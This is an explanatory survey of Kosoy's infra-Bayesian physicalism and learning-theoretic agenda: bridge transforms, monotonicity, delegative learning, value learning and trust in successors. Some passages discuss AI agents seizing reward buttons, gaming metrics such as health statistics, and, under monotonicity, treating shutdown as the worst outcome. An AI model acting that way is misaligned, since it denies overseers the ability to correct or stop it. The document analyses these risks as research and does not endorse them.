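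In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. Given a red room, the agent's program returns either "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand". If the physical universe would look different depending on which one the program returns, then the universe runs the program with a red room as its input, which means the agent exists in that universe and sees a red room. This is the same comparison as in the copying universe, with the choice of hand replacing the bit.

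Observations can then serve as evidence in the usual way. Suppose the agent sees a red room. Under some hypotheses, nothing physical depends on what its program returns for a red room, so those hypotheses don't affect what it should do now. Strictly speaking, the agent never discards them, because it chooses a whole policy in advance, as in updateless decision theory. But the part of the policy that deals with red rooms depends only on the hypotheses in which that part has some effect.

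The agent does not need to be told where its camera is, because the hypothesis includes the physics, and the agent's location follows from which computations the physics runs. The towel hypothesis also becomes appropriately unlikely, because a black camera image is no longer simple to describe in the language of the hypothesis.

An agent's program can be manifest in things other than its body. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes the underlying view as holding that something exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe, in any way. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the closed box depend on what the agent's program returns, so by this test the agent's choice is manifest in the box before the agent physically acts.

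One can object that this only moves the bridge rule into Θ, which has to link the agent's program to physical events. If a hypothesis had to list what the atoms do for each output of the program, the list would be as long as the old rule. Filan asked Kosoy whether someone has to specify this link by hand. She answered that the agent starts with a simplicity prior over all possible links, including no link, and narrows them down with evidence. That explains how the agent could learn the link, but not why the link would have a short description. The description would be short only if the link followed from the laws of physics and mathematical facts about the agent's code, and the agent would still have to do the mathematics.

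### Copies of the agent

Suppose one universe contains a single copy of you and another contains ten, all with the same memories. Some people think you are ten times as likely to be in the universe with ten copies, while others think both are equally likely. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the number of copies doesn't matter, because the bridge transform records only whether a computation's output is manifest.

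Kosoy defended this to Filan by arguing that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers that run the same AI in different rooms look like two copies. But if we move them into the same room, or replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors from cosmic rays, it's unclear when two copies become one. This is a good reason not to build a theory on counting copies. It doesn't quite show that the number is meaningless, since a quantity can be vague in some cases and clear in others.

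Copies that have different experiences do count separately. If the universe runs the agent's program with observations of a red room and also with observations of a green room, the agent exists in both.

Kosoy also wrote a note on the *anthropic trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle about what to expect if minds can be copied and modified. The note uses infra-Bayesianism without physicalism, and it does count copies. One of her examples amounts to a population of robots with three actions. "Flip" shows each robot heads or tails with equal probability. "Copy heads" duplicates every robot whose last flip was heads, and "copy tails" duplicates every robot whose last flip was tails.

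If the robots alternate between "flip" and "copy heads", two thirds of them remember after each round of copying that their last flip was heads. If they use "copy tails" instead, only one third do. The odds that a typical robot would infer from its memories therefore depend on what the robots do after the flip. In an ordinary environment, the odds of a flip can't depend on later actions, so the robots are in a Newcombian environment even though nobody is predicting them.

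Kosoy's solution uses the Nirvana construction. Murphy picks a moment and guesses the robots' policy up to then. The hypothesis simulates the population, picks a robot from it at random, and shows that robot's history to the agent step by step. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, it goes to Nirvana. If the hypothesis is learnable, the average robot will learn it and eventually do nearly as well as the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy thought this would also be the best average result any policy could achieve, but hadn't verified it. She also expects the argument to work for any fixed way of weighting the robots. If it does, an agent doesn't have to decide which way of counting minds is correct.

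In the physicalist theory, by contrast, when "copy heads" duplicates a robot, both copies have the same history, so they count as one until something different happens to them. The duplication alone wouldn't raise the probability of heads to two thirds.

### Quantum mechanics

Physicists disagree about whether an observer in quantum mechanics has copies. The theory describes a system by a wavefunction, which can combine several possible outcomes in a *superposition*. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to one outcome, with a probability given by the Born rule. According to the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and the observer splits into branches that see different outcomes. Kosoy objects to Copenhagen because it assigns probabilities only to observations, which isn't enough for an agent that cares about things it doesn't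 observe. She objects to many-worlds because it has no rule of its own for how likely an observer is to see each outcome.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a simple model. The agent consists of a policy and a memory tape, and it shares one wavefunction, which never collapses, with its environment. Γ is the set of possible policies. A physical state x lists an outcome for every possible measurement of the agent and environment together. The outcomes of each measurement follow the Born rule, but the hypothesis leaves the correlations between measurements open, because quantum mechanics doesn't give joint probabilities for incompatible measurements.

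In one example, the agent measures a particle that is equally likely to be "up" or "down", then takes one of two actions. On the Copenhagen interpretation there is one copy of the agent, and it sees "up" with probability one half. Under the bridge transform, there is a probability of at least one third that one copy sees "up" and another sees "down". This is because some measurement on the agent and particle together has a positive result two thirds of the time under the agent's policy, but never under a policy that responds to "up" differently. A positive result therefore makes the agent's response to "up" manifest, which means that a copy has seen "up". So the probability that no copy sees "up" is at most one third. The same is true of "down" by symmetry, so the probability that either copy is missing is at most two thirds.

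The framework therefore resembles the many-worlds interpretation, except that branches exist only with some probability. It also approximately recovers the Born rule. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that if an observation has a Born probability close to 1, a copy of the agent almost certainly makes it. If the probability is close to 0, the transform allows for a case in which almost certainly no copy makes it. In a comment on the result, Kosoy wrote that once branches no longer interfere with each other, every statistical test a copy can run will agree with the Copenhagen interpretation in the long run.

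The interpretations differ more in the Wigner's friend thought experiment. The friend measures a particle inside a closed lab, and then Wigner measures the whole lab, including the friend. If the friend thinks her measurement collapsed the wavefunction, she expects Wigner to get one of two results with equal probability. Wigner, who assumes no collapse inside the lab, is certain which result he will get. Under the bridge transform, a copy of Wigner certainly sees the result he expects, and a friend who uses the same framework plans for that result too. Kosoy expects agents to agree like this in general, but she and her collaborators hadn't fully formalized the claim.

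Kosoy, who by then had renamed the theory *formal computational realism*, called this a milestone because she hadn't been sure that the framework would give sensible answers. She added that someone still needs to check the result for a newer version of the theory, which drops a restriction on what agents can value. The result is more informative about quantum mechanics than about naturalized induction. The model assumes the Born rule for each measurement and still divides the universe into an agent and an environment. The agent's policy is the only computation in Γ, and the model stipulates how physics depends on it. A realistic version would start from physics in which nothing is marked as the agent, and would need a "theory of origin" to explain how the agent's program comes to be running there. As of 2024, nobody had formalized such a theory.

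## What infra-Bayesian physicalism requires of values and guarantees

The bridge transform lets an agent work out which computations the universe runs, including its own program. To choose a policy, it also needs a loss function and a way to calculate what would happen if its program behaved differently. Kosoy and Appel define both in terms of computations, which restricts what the agent can want.

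### Caring about computations

A physicalist agent can't just have preferences about physical states, because each hypothesis has a different set of physical states. An agent that wants paperclips may find that its best hypothesis describes quantum fields and has no term for paperclips. It could add a translation from fields to paperclips, but this would be another bridge rule, with the same weaknesses as the old one. For instance, a hypothesis that includes the translation would need only a short addition to make a constant of nature double if all the paperclips are red, like the exception for a camera that goes black.

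Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations. The loss is a number L(y, α). As before, y assigns an output to every program, and α contains every such assignment that the physical facts leave open. Neither depends on how a hypothesis describes physics, so the loss means the same thing under every hypothesis.

A selfish agent of this kind cares about the histories on which the universe runs the agent's program. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics that defines them, and then cares whether the universe runs the computations that simulate a diamond-filled world under that theory. Kosoy and Appel work out the simpler case of an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life. A history of the grid counts as real if the universe runs the computations that derive its later states from its earlier ones. Kosoy and Appel leave open how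 to handle physics that involves chance.

A fact about a computation always counts as manifest if the agent's hypothesis implies it, so what exists seems, awkwardly, to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent that has learned the fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains a record of it. They would like a theorem showing that different agents agree about which facts are manifest. Without one, an AI and its user could have the same loss function and still disagree about what exists for them to care about.

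### What would happen under another policy

Since y includes the output of the agent's own program, the agent can evaluate a policy π by keeping only the pairs (y, α) in which its program follows π. If C(π) is the set of these pairs, the loss of π is

L(π) = max over θ in Br of the sum of θ(y, α) × L(y, α) over all (y, α) in C(π).

Br is the result of applying the bridge transform to each hypothesis and combining the results according to the prior.

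Suppose the agent can take $5, for a loss of 0.5, or $10, for a loss of 0.1. If its hypothesis leaves its own choice open, the two policies have these losses and it takes the $10. But if the hypothesis rules out the program taking the $5, the pairs in which it does so have no weight. The sum for taking the $5 is then 0, the best possible loss, so the agent prefers the $5. The theory avoids this version of the five-and-ten problem by requiring Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own future behaviour, which Kosoy says is necessary for counterfactuals to mean anything. The rule is clear, but Demski and Garrabrant asked about an agent that can work out what it will do, and the rule requires such an agent to keep its choice open.

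It is also unclear on which histories the program has to follow π. Someone might run it with a false memory of having pressed a button that it would never press. Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for its response to a history only if the universe also runs the program on every earlier part of that history and gets the actions the history records, and only if the agent's computer is working correctly. They argue that no agent could have learning guarantees if it were responsible for copies with fake memories, because learning requires trusting one's memory. They call this definition tentative. The one result supporting it is that C(π) doesn't depend on what π does in histories that π itself could never produce.

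### A score instead of an ideal agent

The theory has no equivalent of AIXI. A physicalist agent has to be a program that the universe could run, so an uncomputable agent isn't a candidate. Kosoy and Appel instead give each program G a score, its *physicalist intelligence*:

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G\*)].

G\* is the policy that G actually follows, and π is a random policy drawn from a distribution that normally favours simple ones. If π does at least as well as G\* with probability 1/1,024, the score is 10 in base-2 logarithms. A program's score is always finite if the distribution gives every computable policy a nonzero probability, because π might be G\* itself. Kosoy and Appel expected that scores could be arbitrarily high when there is no time limit, because a program can obtain its own code and search for a policy whose loss is almost minimal, but they listed the proof as an open problem.

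In 2023 Kosoy wrote that an ideal agent seems impossible to define in this framework, or is at least a less natural idea. Part of the difficulty is that the problem changes with the agent's program, because the universe may respond to one piece of code and not to another, and a selfish agent's loss refers to its own code. Kosoy also said that a program can refer to its own code in more than one way, so the theory can give several different recommendations.

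Performance guarantees are still possible, because regret needs only a benchmark, and the lowest L(π) for the agent's own code could serve as one. AIXI, by contrast, is an ideal agent with no useful regret bound. The score alone isn't a guarantee by Kosoy's standard, because it only measures performance averaged over a prior.

### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so Murphy can always choose to have more computations running. If a hypothesis allows the pair (y, α), it also allows y paired with any subset of α that contains y, and a smaller set makes more facts about computations manifest.

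The two toy universes show how this affects the agent's preferences. The program must be running in the copying universe but may or may not be running in the constant one.

| Loss function | Copying universe | Constant universe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 if the program runs, 0.9 if not | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 if the program runs, 0.2 if not | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An agent that wants the program to run prefers the copying universe. But an agent that wants it not to run, perhaps because the program simulates someone in pain, is indifferent between the two universes, since Murphy assumes the program is running in the constant universe too.

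In general, Kosoy and Appel show that one can replace L(y, α) by the highest loss among all the smaller sets without changing the loss of any policy. They might as well require from the start that

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever y ∈ α ⊆ α′.

Under the *monotonicity principle*, running more programs can never increase the loss if the outputs of all programs stay the same, so no computation can count as bad merely because it runs.

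Kosoy's example is a selfish agent that can experience only a red room and a green room. Suppose the red room is agony and the green room is pleasant. The agent can prefer a universe with only the green room to one with only the red room. But a universe with neither must be at least as bad as one with only the red room, and a universe with both must be at least as good as one with only the green room.

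For selfish agents in general, Kosoy and Appel suggest using the loss of the agent's best-off copy. If one copy's life has a loss of 0.2 and another's has a loss of 0.8, the agent's loss is 0.2. When a copy's history stops early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. They admit that this formula is somewhat arbitrary, but under any selfish loss function that obeys the principle, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy never hurts. They note that this is an obstacle to getting a selfish agent to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about.

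### Whether people could have such values

Most people can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. Reviewing the theory about a year after it appeared, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange, but she still considered the theory her best guess about naturalized induction.

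The original post suggests several answers. Kosoy and Appel found one most plausible: perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Nothing in our evolution required us to think of our minds as ordinary parts of the universe, and it took us centuries to start doing so. We might then need a separate theory of agents that live in a physicalist universe but treat their own point of view as special.

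Another answer is that nobody can learn from experience what death is like, so an agent should give some weight to an afterlife. The agent would then rank death above the worst outcome, and someone who prefers death to torture would be expressing a belief about what follows death. This is hard to accept as an account of what people mean, because someone who is certain that death is the end can still prefer it to torture, and can also be glad that a distant world of suffering doesn't exist. Kosoy and Appel also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept the principle.

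"Infra-Bayesian Physicalism" argues that the monotonicity principle might do little damage in practice. If an AI adopted its user's loss function in a form that obeys the principle, it could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. It could also choose wrongly if it created several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible. The paper suggests that an AI would seldom have a reason to do this, though one serving both Alice and Bob might make a separate world for each, and Alice's might contain atrocities against Bob. In a more ordinary case, an AI might find it useful to simulate people in distress while planning, and under the principle these simulations would never count against the plan.

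Matolcsi (2023), in *infra bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity*, bases an objection on the premise, which Kosoy shares, that if one person is being tortured, torturing an exact copy of them adds little or nothing to the badness. The total badness might stay the same however many copies there are, or it might grow with the logarithm or square root of their number. Matolcsi thinks a good decision theory should be able to accommodate this common intuition.

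This is a problem even without the bridge transform. Suppose the badness of suffering is the square root of the number of identical cases, and the agent can prevent one case nearby. Its hypothesis leaves open what happens in distant parts of the universe, so Murphy puts a million identical cases there. Preventing the nearby one then reduces the badness by only 0.0005, compared with 1 if it were the only case. For good experiences, Murphy assumes there are none elsewhere, so creating one has its full value. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to create happiness and almost none to prevent suffering. If badness were proportional to the number of cases, preventing one would reduce it by the same amount however many others there were.

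An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent can partly avoid this result by giving weight to a separate hypothesis that there are no such cases elsewhere. If that hypothesis has a weight of 0.3, preventing the nearby case is worth at least 0.3. This doesn't work in the original physicalist theory, because no hypothesis can rule out that a computation is running.

### A transform that assumes less is running

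Kosoy later added a note to her 2023 article saying that there is now a "seemingly satisfactory solution to monotonicity". In the new version, a hypothesis is a set of measures over pairs (y, α), with y in α. For any measure in the set and any function s from Γ to Γ, replacing y with s(y) in every pair and deleting the pairs in which s(y) is not in α must give a measure that is also in the set.

Kosoy roughly interprets this condition to mean that a program must run if its output determines whether another program runs, and that logically equivalent programs either all run or all don't. Unlike the old definition, the condition doesn't imply that Murphy can always add computations, so the loss function no longer has to be monotonic.

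To obtain such hypotheses from theories of physics, Kosoy defines a *conservative bridge transform*. It starts from the old transform and keeps only the maximal measures, which have as much weight and as few manifest facts as possible. It then adds every measure one can get from these by the replacement and deletion just described. As a result, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

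In the constant universe, the maximal measures put all their weight on α = {0, 1}, so the program isn't running. In the copying universe it still has to run. An agent with a loss of 0.9 if the program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't now prefers the constant universe, as it should.

However, Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar idea in 2021, keeping only the maximal measures, and thought it would be an easy but unsatisfactory fix. A more detailed description of a universe would no longer just narrow the agent's uncertainty, which they expected to interfere with learning. For example, suppose the constant universe has a second bit, which the agent can't see and which always equals the program's output. Under the new transform, a description with only the first bit implies that the program isn't running, and a description with both bits implies that it is. The agent's observations are the same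 either way, so the choice between the descriptions depends on its prior.

Kosoy accepts that a form of the old restriction remains. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits the guarantees it can have. Someone who wants to prevent suffering can now state that goal in the theory, but there may be no regret bound for achieving it. The change also doesn't fully answer Matolcsi's objection, since a hypothesis can still leave distant parts of the universe unspecified, which lets Murphy choose what happens there.

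Kosoy's note states the main properties of the new transform without detailed proofs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes its name from this change, but nobody outside the research programme seems to have published a check of the new transform. The results about quantum mechanics, for example, used the old one.

Kosoy has proposed another way to avoid monotonicity, by letting the AI treat its user as a special part of the universe. Each hypothesis would specify the user's actions and observations, and the loss could depend on them in any way. This reintroduces a bridge rule, but for the user rather than the AI. The AI might then believe an improbable hypothesis about living in a simulation, but Kosoy argues that the user would find the same hypothesis convincing, so the two wouldn't disagree.

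She chose the theory's newer name, *formal computational realism*, to bring it closer to the terms academic philosophers use. She thinks the theory can even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it implies that a physical theory means nothing without beliefs about computable mathematics. The nearest existing views she found are ontic structural realism, which treats structure as the basic reality, and Luciano Floridi's information realism.

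### What physicalist agents can learn

In the original post, Kosoy and Appel say they expect physicalist agents to learn faster because their hypotheses don't need bridge rules, but they don't prove a regret bound. They list proving one as an open problem and suggest starting with the case where the agent can discover the true hypothesis through an experiment at little loss. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems because she had mostly been working on bandits. As of 2026, there seems to be no published regret bound or working learning algorithm for physicalist agents.

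Infra-Bayesian physicalism provably agrees with the ordinary infra-Bayesian theory when there is a real boundary between agent and environment. If one translates an ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis into physicalist terms, every policy keeps the same loss. Every policy therefore also keeps the same regret, so existing guarantees carry over to these hypotheses. This requires that the environment doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations, and that the other programs the agent can run don't depend on its policy.

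The agreement can therefore fail in Newcomb's problem. In the transparent version, suppose Omega predicts by running the agent's program in front of a full box. If the agent takes both boxes, the simulated copy gets $101 and the real one gets $1. Since the best-off copy determines a selfish agent's loss, taking both boxes looks better than taking one and getting $100. Kosoy and Appel expected that unselfish agents could avoid this mistake. They also suggested that Omega might stop the simulation early, so the simulated copy would count as dead and no longer be the best-off. But this second remedy relies on the monotonicity principle.

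Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents, which she calls a candidate for the ultimate standard for an agent. Under this definition, the agent learns about mathematics by running programs. It isn't required to learn which physical universe it lives in, because traps make that impossible in general. A module called the Learner sends programs to a Simulator and receives their outputs. After a training period of length τ, the Learner writes a program for a Controller, which then acts in the world.

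Let Θ be a hypothesis about mathematics. Simplifying Kosoy's notation, the condition is

sum over τ < N of A(τ) ≤ sum over τ < N of [B(τ) + P(τ) × ε(Θ, N)].

A(τ) is the agent's expected loss after training for τ, calculated from Θ and a fixed prior about physics. B(τ) is the lowest loss any policy of the Learner could achieve at that training length, given how it behaves at shorter ones. P(τ) is the highest probability, under Θ and the prior, that the universe contains the agent. The regret bound ε must go to zero as N grows. Because of the factor P(τ), regret must be low even if the agent is unlikely to exist.

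The definition ignores the side effects of running programs during training, including any suffering they might simulate, because an agent that took these into account couldn't experiment freely. It also tolerates small differences between probability distributions. The Learner often has to test programs at random, because otherwise Murphy could misbehave on exactly the programs the Learner was going to test.

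Naturalized induction therefore has a regret condition, but Kosoy hasn't proved that any algorithm satisfies it for an interesting class of hypotheses. The condition also covers only part of the original problem. If Cai, the agent that may be a tile in a grid, satisfied it, Cai would learn enough mathematics to work out approximately what a Bayesian with its prior would do, but could still fall into a trap if that prior gave too little weight to the true laws.

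The claim that physicalist agents learn faster depends on how ε varies with the hypothesis. Kosoy expects ε to depend on the hypothesis's length and the computing power needed to test it, but nobody has yet derived this dependence for a particular class.

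## Self-modification, logical uncertainty, delegation and subsystem alignment

An embedded agent's hardware and software are part of the world, so the agent or an attacker who breaks in can change them. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent can be sure that it changes itself only in ways that help, and that its goals survive the changes. Kosoy treats a harmful change like a break-in under Cartesian duality, where the agent enters a state it can never leave.

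This removes the need for a special account of self-modification, but the agent's hypotheses now contain traps. If the agent doesn't know which changes to its code are fatal, the hypothesis class is unlearnable, as with the two unmarked buttons.

### An advisor who avoids traps

Many learning theorists assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and compare the agent, in each episode, with the best it could still do given what has already happened, so earlier disasters don't count against the agent. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms built to meet this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. These algorithms are unsuitable for a spaceship or a surgical robot unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters about the real task.

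Her alternative is the advisor described earlier, who can act in the agent's place. Her theorem requires the advisor to be *ε-sane*, which means that it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and that in every state it has a probability above ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. With ε = 0.01, the advisor can take harmless but useless actions almost 99% of the time.

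Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the advisor's behaviour. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what it sees.

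For example, suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, action a earns 1 at every step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. A sane advisor takes only a in the first world and only b in the second. The agent delegates the first step, sees the advisor take a, and rules out the second world. From then on it takes a itself.

With N hypotheses, the regret is at most proportional to

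N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(1/4),

with further factors that depend on ε, the number of actions, the cost of ordinary mistakes and the logarithm of N. The number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an agent that looks 100 million steps ahead, these powers of 1 − γ are 0.01 and 100, so it needs the advisor for only a tiny fraction of its steps. An agent that always delegated would have no such guarantee. In a bandit where every lever is harmless, an advisor who picks levers at random is sane, and an agent that always defers to it never improves.

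This theorem applies to an agent that gets only one attempt, as the problem requires, but its bound is weak. With 100 hypotheses, N^(3/2) is 1,000, so even if we ignore the other factors, the bound is vacuous unless the agent looks more than a trillion steps ahead. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. It also assumes realizability, meaning that one hypothesis must be exactly right about both the world and the advisor.

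The advisor must have no chance of making a fatal mistake, which excludes any real person. In 2018, Kosoy hoped to allow a low rate of such mistakes. She also noted that the advisor has to be ready to act at any moment, which is unrealistic if the agent acts many times a second. Treating a stretch of actions as one choice would help the advisor but make the regret bound exponentially worse.

The agenda has only a proposal for deliberate self-improvement, in which the AI would suggest a change to its code, explain in writing why the change is safe and useful, and leave the decision to the advisor. Kosoy expected the explanations to be honest, because the AI would choose them from those the advisor might have written. This restriction would presumably also limit the AI to improvements that the advisor could have explained.

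### Exploring from safe ground

An agent without an advisor may still know a few safe actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an approach called the *expanding safety envelope*, in which the agent explores those actions, learns that some others are safe, explores them too, and so on. A robot that knows only that the ground floor of a house is safe may see from there that the stairs are sound, and then see from the top of the stairs that the landing is sound too. It never enters a room if the only way to test the floor is to step on it.

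The agent's benchmark is then the best policy that uses only safe actions it could discover in this way. This standard is weaker than ordinary regret, but the agent may be able to meet it. The approach doesn't help with the two unmarked buttons, because the agent has no safe action to start from.

Kosoy hasn't proved a guarantee of this kind. The main obstacle is that an agent with a rich prior always has some hypothesis under which the next step is fatal, so it can establish safety only approximately. She thinks it is probably intractable to prove any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risks. She suggests asking for a guarantee only when the agent's current beliefs are close to beliefs under which it could discover safe actions step by step.

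### Learning what programs do

An agent could know the exact laws of physics and the exact initial state of the universe and still not know whether it will rain tomorrow, because the calculation is too long to carry out. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. Bayesian theory cannot represent it, because a Bayesian agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

No computable assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory. So if an agent assigns probabilities to these statements and updates whenever it proves one, its prior contains no correct hypothesis, and its beliefs swing back and forth as it proves more theorems. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction* (the Garrabrant induction mentioned earlier) to address this problem. Ideal Bayesian beliefs protect an agent against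 every set of bets that is sure to lose money. Logical induction weakens this requirement to cover only bets that someone could work out quickly.

Kosoy's counterpart is the *metacognitive agent*. Besides its ordinary actions and observations, it has an internal interface through which it can run any program and see the output. It can therefore learn facts about computations from experience. For instance, an agent that lacks the compute to simulate a whole bridge can simulate many small pieces, notice a pattern in the results, and rely on it for the rest.

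This also allows an unusual kind of hypothesis about the physical world, such as "the world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior". This hypothesis is short and covers every computable world. The agent doesn't know what the programs in the prior do, but it can investigate by running them. In principle, an agent smaller than its world could therefore have a correct hypothesis about the world. It still needs partial hypotheses about computations, because it can't have a complete one.

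The internal interface also helps with traps. Running a program seldom does permanent damage, so the agent can experiment with programs even when no other experiments are safe. If it survives long enough, it can learn enough about computations to act approximately as a Bayesian with its prior would, though a bad prior can still lead it into a trap. Kosoy adds that the agent could arguably use what it learns to improve its own learning algorithm.

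*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises four objections to logical induction as a substitute:

- It is only about beliefs, whereas Kosoy wants a guarantee about how well the agent achieves its goals.
- Its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rate. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be "astronomically inefficient", while a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.
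- It takes no account of whether the computation is feasible.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

The objection about beliefs reflects a difference in aims. Demski and Garrabrant asked what good reasoning about mathematics is when one can't know all the consequences of one's beliefs, and a theory of belief is a direct answer to that question. The other objections describe real gaps, but metacognitive agents haven't closed them. Logical induction has an algorithm with a proven guarantee, while metacognitive agents have only a framework and, in the physicalist version, the candidate regret condition described earlier. In a later review of her own article, Kosoy wrote that an in-depth analysis of these agents was "still pending".

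One possible starting point is a known result about finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states. A learner can identify such a machine with a reasonable number of questions if it can ask what the machine does on a given input and where a proposed description of the machine is wrong. A metacognitive agent can answer the first question by running a program, and it can often answer the second by making predictions from its current description until one fails.

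### Goals about things the agent can't see

Robust delegation includes the problem of giving a goal to an agent more capable than oneself. AIXI's programmers could press a reward button whenever they liked what it did, but AIXI would then do best by seizing the button. Demski and Garrabrant observe that this incentive disappears if the agent scores the expected results of its plans with a utility function, because that function assigns no value to seizing a button. Someone then has to specify the function, including what it refers to in the world.

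Kosoy's work on value ontology addresses what the function refers to. In her setting of *hidden rewards*, the reward depends on states that are described in a fixed vocabulary and that the agent doesn't directly observe. Each hypothesis has its own, more detailed states and a translation from them into that vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes the number of people with malaria, an agent that wants that number to fall gains nothing by falsifying the health statistics.

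The definitions of regret and learnability carry over to hidden rewards, but learning becomes harder, even without traps. Suppose an agent gives each new patient drug A or drug B and never learns the outcome. In world 1 only A works, and in world 2 only B does. No mistake is final, because the agent can choose again with each patient. But its observations are the same in both worlds, so its regret is at least one half in one of them, as with the two buttons.

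An existing theory called *partial monitoring* classifies which problems without changing states a learner can handle. Extending it to agents that plan ahead is an open problem. Kosoy has a learnability result for a related class, *instrumental reward functions*, but she knows no simple way to specify a goal in that form.

A fixed vocabulary can also restrict what the agent expects to see, and there is no reason to expect a restriction that comes from the agent's values to hold in the world. Kosoy therefore looks for vocabularies compatible with every possible sequence of observations. She also wants the goals to be learnable and to be about more than observations. She at first doubted that a finite vocabulary could meet all these conditions, but later reported a way to construct examples.

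The survey's harder question is what an agent should do when its goal uses concepts that don't fit the world at all. The hidden-rewards setting doesn't answer this, because each hypothesis comes with a translation of the goal. Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs no translation because it attaches value to computations, but someone still has to specify which computations matter.

### The user's goals under the user's beliefs

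*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a criterion for passing on goals successfully: an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's beliefs. From the user's point of view, this is the rational AI to run. A user might prefer an AI with more accurate beliefs than their own, but Kosoy replies that an AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still make better decisions than the user by gathering more evidence or thinking faster.

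This is more precise than anything the survey says about serving someone's goals, but it assumes that the user has a utility function and coherent beliefs, and Demski and Garrabrant's toddler may have neither. Kosoy argues that we make this assumption whenever we ask which AI we *should* build, since the question makes sense only if we have values. She compares a person's values to the sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers use without difficulty even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison works if the vagueness is small. But different ways of asking the toddler what it wants produce quite different answers, and a theory would have to show that the differences don't matter.

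Her tool for this measures how far a policy counts as an agent. For each possible goal and set of beliefs, take the number of bits needed to specify a policy that does equally well, and subtract the number needed to state the goal and beliefs. If these numbers are 600 and 100, the score is 500. The trivial goal of behaving exactly like this policy scores about zero, because stating it takes as many bits as specifying the policy itself. The goal with the highest score is the best candidate for what the agent wants. Kosoy conjectured that for an ideal agent this would determine the goal almost uniquely. The conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

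*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound for an agent that learns its goals from an advisor. The advisor knows both the world and the reward, and the agent knows neither. The bound requires the advisor to choose the optimal action more often than any other, as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains. Kosoy could weaken this requirement to sanity only by letting the agent see the reward.

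So the agent can learn the advisor's goals only if the advisor already pursues them well. Kosoy illustrated the difficulty in 2018 with a person who declines to bet $100 on beating Garry Kasparov at chess. An AI that could win the game can't tell whether the person expected to lose or just doesn't want the money.

Her more ambitious proposal, *physicalist superimitation*, is still informal. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find the agents in that universe and pick out the user as the one in close contact with the AI when it was switched on. It would then infer the user's goals and pursue them more effectively than the user could. It would infer these goals only from the user as they were before it began to influence them. This restriction responds directly to a problem in the survey, where an AI that has to satisfy people's desires gives them a drug that makes them want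 only the drug.

### Trusting a more capable successor

You can plan a drive to a new city without planning every turn of the wheel, because you trust your later self to handle the details. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of this kind of trust, which they call *Vingean reflection*. An agent should be able to rely on a smarter successor to pursue the original agent's goals without predicting the successor's actions.

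The difficulty again involves Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own conclusions is inconsistent. One that trusts its future self for no reason can be consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it always expects to do it later. Existing results cover only limited agents, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome.

Part of the successor question in the survey is how an agent could come to trust a successor by its own reasoning. The learning-theoretic agenda has no developed counterpart to this. Someone with a proof that an AI meets Kosoy's criterion could trust it without predicting its actions, but the human theorist has that proof, not the agent. The agent can't learn which successors to trust by trial and error if one bad successor would be a trap. In 2018 Kosoy suggested treating self-modification as a cooperative game among all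 possible versions of the agent, in which a change of goals counts as a trap.

She deliberately leaves out *corrigibility*, another of the survey's delegation problems, which is getting a successor to accept correction even when it has a reason to resist. She doesn't consider it a natural concept, so she expects it to be hard to formalize, although she thinks some weak versions may be feasible.

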